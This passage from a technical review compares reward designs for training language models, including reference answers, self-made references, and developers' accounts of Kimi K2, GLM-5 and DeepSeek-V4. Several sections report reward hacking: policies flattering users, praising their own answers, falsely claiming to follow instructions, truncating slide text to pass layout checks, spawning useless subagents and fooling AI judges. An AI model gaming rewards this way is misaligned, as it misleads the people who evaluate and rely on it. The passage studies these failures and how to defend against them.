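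Weaker references gave uneven results. When the reference answers came from GPT-4o-mini instead of DeepSeek-V3, showing them to the judge raised Llama's AlpacaEval score by only 1.8 points but its Arena-Hard score by 16.6. A weaker reference should not help three times as much as a stronger one on Arena-Hard, so at least one of these runs was probably unusual.

The policies still scored well below DeepSeek-V3, which wrote their references and scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. The rule against going beyond the reference therefore probably did little harm here. It would matter more for a policy that was already as good as its references.

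The judge compared only responses written before the second round began, so the experiment also says little about reward hacking.

### When the judge can solve the problem

A reference should matter less when the judge can work out the answer itself. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a simple program can't check reliably. They used judges of two sizes, with and without references, and tested each trained model on five mathematics competitions. The model averaged 35.2 before training.

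| Judge | Without reference | With reference | Difference | Difference without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.84 | 40.70 | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.88 | 41.16 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 43.41 | 43.24 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

On average, the reference helped the small judge, which was no better at mathematics than the policy, and made no useful difference to the large one. These averages fit the expectation, but most of the small judge's gain came from one competition, HMMT 2024, on which its policy's score rose from 26.7 to 33.3. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves that competition out. Without it, the three differences are small and similar.

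The results were reversed on a separate physics test, where references lowered the score of the policy trained with the small judge by 0.9 points and raised the scores of those trained with the two large judges by 1.8 and 0.6 points. References probably made little difference in any of these runs. Replacing the small judge with the untrained large one, without a reference, raised the mathematics score by 3.0 points, more than giving either judge a reference did.

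This is surprising after *VerifyBench*, where a reference raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 points. Part of the difference may be that the benchmark's responses came from 22 models, some of them strong, whereas here a large judge checked a much weaker policy, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot. A less accurate judge can also train a policy nearly as well as a more accurate one if its errors are mostly random. Without a reference, the judge also has to examine the whole solution, which may teach the policy something that a comparison of final answers does not.

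The trained judge also relied on references more than it appears to in the table. It was trained on responses that GPT-OSS-120B had marked as correct or incorrect, probably with access to the known answers. If so, the references had already influenced the judge before the policy's training began.

References did not make up for a poor checker, either. With the same problems and references, training with the rule-based program Math-Verify gave an average score of only 35.7, barely better than no training. Training with the large judge gave a far higher average without any references.

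### References made from the policy's own responses

Many tasks have neither an expert's answer nor a stronger model to write one. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) make the reference from the policy's own attempts. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model combines them into one answer. In mathematics, a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the combined one and 0 otherwise. For health questions, the frozen model turns the combined answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria, GPT-4o checks each response against them, and the reward is the share of criteria the response meets.

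The method raised three small models' scores by up to 30% on HealthBench and 33% on the mathematics test MATH-500, relative to their starting scores. For MATH-500, the models trained on the test's own 500 problems, but without seeing the correct answers. On HealthBench, using criteria worked better than asking the judge whether a response matched the combined answer. For two of the three models, it worked about as well as using physician-written criteria.

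Combining responses can produce a better reference than taking the most common answer. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the combined answer was right 85% of the time and the most common answer 81%. The two differed on 4.8% of problems, and the combined answer was right in 86% of those cases. When Jayalath and colleagues gave the frozen model only one response, it improved accuracy by one point, so the benefit came from comparing several attempts.

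However, the combined answer seldom corrects a mistake that all the responses share. All eight responses were wrong and the combined answer was right on only about 1% of problems. A mistake that most of the responses share is more dangerous. If six of the eight make the same error and the combined answer adopts it, GRPO gives each wrong response an advantage of +0.58 and each correct one −1.73. Training then removes the correct answers that the policy still produced. Average accuracy can still rise if the majority is right on most problems.

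Omissions can spread in the same way. If none of the eight responses to a question about chest pain recommends emergency care, the combined answer probably won't either, and no criterion will cover it. GPT-4o may be able to detect that the advice is missing, but its task is only to check the criteria it receives.

The reward also saturates as training continues. The policy's responses become more alike, leaving fewer disagreements for the frozen model to resolve, and Jayalath and colleagues found that improvement levelled off. In mathematics, once all eight responses give the same answer, the combined answer nearly always matches it, and every response then earns full reward even if the answer is wrong.

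## Developers' reports: which formats are used to train released models

Developers have published accounts of the rewards they use to train models for release, which show what works at a much larger scale than most of the experiments so far. Moonshot AI describes its rewards in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Zhipu AI in *GLM-5* (2026), and DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). MiniMax-M1, which uses stored answers in two ways, is another example.

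Developers' reports seldom compare judging formats with everything else held fixed, and they omit most failed runs. A strong model therefore doesn't show that its developer chose the best reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot's public material on one of K2.5's rewards lists the components but gives too little detail to reproduce the result. Developers of closed models rarely publish even this much. Papers from company research teams, such as Pairwise-RL and *Writing-Zero*, contain more controlled tests, but they don't establish that a released model used the method.

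| Model | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks | Scale for open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | Judge grades agreement with an answer key on five levels, among other checks | Comparison with a stored response | −1, 0 or 1 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Programs, tests and judges | Pairwise comparison of siblings | A ranking |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Mainly rules | Judges with several sets of criteria | "Granular", range not given |
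| GLM-5 (2026) | Judges or programs, right or wrong | Rules, scalar reward models and judges that write out a verdict | Varies, range not given |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Rules and tests | The policy itself judges, using written criteria | Not given |

### Checkable tasks

When a task has a checkable answer, these developers mostly reward correctness directly instead of asking which of two solutions is better. For GLM-5, Zhipu assigned each source of mathematics, science and coding problems a judge or a program that returned a right-or-wrong reward. It chose mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve.

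Problems that the policy rarely solves need large groups of sampled answers. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight answers has no correct one in 66% of cases, while a group of 32 has none in 19%. Zhipu used groups of 32, but doesn't give this as its reason.

Moonshot trained K2 on problems of moderate difficulty because very easy and very hard ones "may produce little signal". This is a way to address saturation by changing the prompts without changing the judge. It is harder to apply to essays, because a judge that gives every competent essay a 9 makes almost every prompt look too easy.

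Zhipu also found that the choice of judge matters even when the correct answer is known. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online, its model's score depended on the judge and the judge's instructions. Zhipu chose OpenAI's o3-mini because its verdicts agreed best with human annotation. Zhipu used this judge for evaluation, but the same disagreements between judges would change the rewards in training.

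### Kimi K2 ranks its own responses

Moonshot trained K2 with pairwise comparisons on tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then ranks them by comparing them in pairs. It applies three general criteria (clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity), some rules against reward hacking, and criteria that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of request. Some criteria can be mandatory, and K2 can weigh the others against its own judgment.

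Two of the rules against hacking are specific. A response must not open with a compliment to the user or explain why it is good or how well it fulfils the request. The second rule targets a behaviour seen in Alibaba's scalar-reward policy, which appended long explanations of its own merits, and in Liu and colleagues' deceptive policies. Moonshot doesn't describe the runs behind these rules, but it probably saw something similar. For detailed instructions, it added a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. It also penalized responses that exceeded a length limit for the type of task, because outside reasoning tasks the benefits of longer answers often didn't justify the extra length.

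Moonshot warns that the criteria may make K2 sound too certain, because the critic penalizes phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favours a single clear answer. The pairwise format may add to the problem, since Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive style swayed comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

A model that judges itself can also learn to approve its own mistakes, as Zhou's model did on school mathematics. Moonshot guards against this by continuing to train the critic on K2's latest responses to verifiable tasks, where the right verdict is known. This should keep the critic's judgments of correctness up to date as the policy changes. It is less clear that training on mathematics and code improves the critic's judgments of poems.

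#### A familiar update

K2's training objective, averaged over the sampled responses, is to minimize

$$\left(r(y)-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^2,$$

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and τ controls how far one update may go. For a single response, this reaches its minimum of zero when

$$\pi_\theta(y)=\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\bar r)/\tau}.$$

This is the multiplicative update from the theory of self-play, with a step size of 1/τ. Moonshot doesn't explain how it turns a ranking into numbers, but if the reward is a response's win rate against others in its group, K2's training on open-ended tasks is an approximate form of self-play. Circular preferences would then be a concern, as they are in the theory. Ranking the responses prevents circular preferences within a group, but the critic could still prefer A to B in one group, B to C in another and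 C to A in a third.

K2 scored 54.5 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-V2 and 85.0 on creative writing. The deceptive 8-billion-parameter policy that Liu and colleagues trained with a pairwise judge scored higher on both, so these scores alone are weak evidence of quality. Blind votes by people are better evidence, and in July 2025 K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the public LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 such votes. However, those votes reflect all of K2's training, including the parts that used no comparisons.

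### Judges with detailed criteria

For K2.5, Moonshot extended its use of AI judges from conversation to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished work such as documents. It says the judges make fine-grained assessments of qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal, because rules and yes-or-no checks miss many of the differences that users care about. Moonshot uses several alternative sets of criteria to prevent the policy from adapting to one set of preferences. Its description does not specify whether the judge scores responses one at a time or in pairs.

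K2.5 uses judges in addition to verified rewards, so it matters how the two are combined. Li and colleagues showed that a policy trained on a sum of rewards can end up optimizing only the easier part. K2.5's training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which should at least keep small differences in a judge's scores from causing large updates.

DeepSeek says it abandoned scalar reward models in V4 because they require extensive human annotation. Instead, the policy judges responses against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to write at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring "highly robust" and works better with only a small, varied set of human annotations, but it gives no measurements alongside these claims.

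When the policy also acts as the judge, the scoring standard can shift during training. The same response may earn a different score at step 1,000 than at step 100, even with absolute scoring. A rising reward could then mean that the policy writes better responses or that it scores them more leniently. Only a fixed judge or human raters could distinguish the two.

To train GLM-5, Zhipu keeps scalar reward models and combines them with rules and generative judges, which are language models that write out their verdicts. It finds rules precise but narrow. Scalar models give steadier rewards and train efficiently, but the policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns. Generative judges are harder to exploit this way, but their verdicts vary more.

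Scalar models may be exploitable partly because they are steady, since the policy can learn to use a consistent error. Zhipu's view also fits the *Writing-Zero* result, in which the judge that reasoned was less accurate but trained the better writer. But the experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that reasoning judges can be deceived too.

Zhipu also uses expert human responses as "anchors" for style and quality, because it found that optimizing on model-written text alone led to verbose, formulaic answers. It doesn't specify whether a judge compares new responses with the human ones, which would make them a fixed baseline, or the policy learns to imitate them.

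### Hacking that developers describe

The clearest cases of reward hacking in these reports involve programmed measurements, not AI judges. To train GLM-5 to make slides, Zhipu rewarded properties of the page's code, the layout after rendering, and visual features such as the amount of blank space. The policy learned to satisfy the layout measurements by cutting off text that was too long or manipulating the spacing. Zhipu then closed the loopholes in the rendering software.

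After training, 92% of pages had the required 16:9 aspect ratio, up from 40%. This is weak evidence of better slides, since a program can reward the aspect ratio directly. Human raters preferred GLM-5's slides to the older GLM-4.5's, with an overall win rate of 67.5%. This is stronger evidence, although the two models differ in much more than their slide rewards.

Moonshot describes a similar problem with K2.5, which can divide a task among several copies of a model called subagents. The coordinating model tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot rewarded it for starting subagents. It could then raise its reward by starting many of them without dividing the task in any useful way. The full reward adds a term for subtasks that the subagents finish:

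$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}.$$

A coordinator could still exploit the second term by assigning trivial subtasks. Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on r_perf, the result of the whole task.

The lack of equally concrete cases involving judges doesn't mean that such cases are rare, because they may be harder to notice. Anyone who looks at a slide can see that its text is cut off, but a response that fools the training judge may also get a high score from the developer's evaluation judge. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, responses that fooled the judge looked like progress until the researchers read them.

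### Distillation after reinforcement learning

DeepSeek and Zhipu both finish training with a stage that needs no judge. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists with GRPO, then uses more than ten of them as teachers for a single final model. This final stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model, V3.2. Zhipu uses earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers to recover skills that later training had weakened.

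In both cases the final model, the student, writes the responses, and a teacher's probabilities show which words to reinforce. In Zhipu's version, each word gets the advantage

$$A=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{word})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(\text{word})}.$$

If the teacher gives a word a probability of 60% and the student gives it 30%, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69. If the probabilities match, the advantage is zero. Because the signal doesn't depend on other responses to the same prompt, Zhipu could reduce the group size to one. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next word, because using only the word the student wrote gave a noisy estimate and often made training unstable.

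The training signal in this stage fades only as the student comes to match its teacher, so it can't saturate the way a judge's scores do. But the student also picks up whatever the teacher learned from its judge, including any habit of writing what the judge rewards. The judging format therefore still affects the released model, though less directly.

### AgentTune's two modes

*WeChat-YATT* (2025), which describes a library for large-scale training, warns that generative judges can leave much of the hardware idle. The system loses time swapping models in and out of memory, and a few slow responses hold up the rest. Using the policy as its own judge, as Moonshot and DeepSeek do, could reduce the swapping, but neither company gives this as a reason.

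*A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentTune, a library for training agents that use tools. Its judge can score each attempt independently (absolute mode) or see all the attempts in one prompt and rank them strictly (relative mode). The paper calls the relative mode a "better signal for GRPO".

A strict ranking prevents tied groups but has the drawbacks of any forced choice. An agent's attempts are also long, so comparing many at once may be difficult. In the image experiment by Chang and colleagues, showing the judge all eight images together worked no better than ranking them by separate scores. Lyngkhoi and colleagues don't compare the modes in their main training experiment. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to search legal contracts, rewarding correct answers, relevant evidence and few searches, which raised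 the share of exactly correct answers from 60% to 69%.

They also intend the judge mainly for evaluation, despite recommending the relative mode for GRPO. They think calling an outside model for every attempt during training adds a long delay and improves the signal only slightly. Ranking the whole group needs only one call, which should reduce the delay. For training, they offer a small text classifier instead. It is fast but doesn't reason before scoring, and policies exploited that kind of judge most crudely in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

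AgentTune includes several defences against hacking. One caps the judge's score at 0.2 when an answer shares no words with the retrieved text. This blocks some invented answers, but a policy could evade it by repeating a few words from the text. Another picks the judge's instructions at random for each call, so the policy can't adapt to one fixed version.

Random instructions work better in the relative mode. Suppose eight attempts are equally good, but the judge scores them 8 under one version of the instructions and 9 under another. If each attempt gets its own random version and four get each, GRPO turns the difference into advantages of −1 and +1. In the relative mode, the judge uses the same instructions for the whole group, so a harsher version affects every attempt alike.
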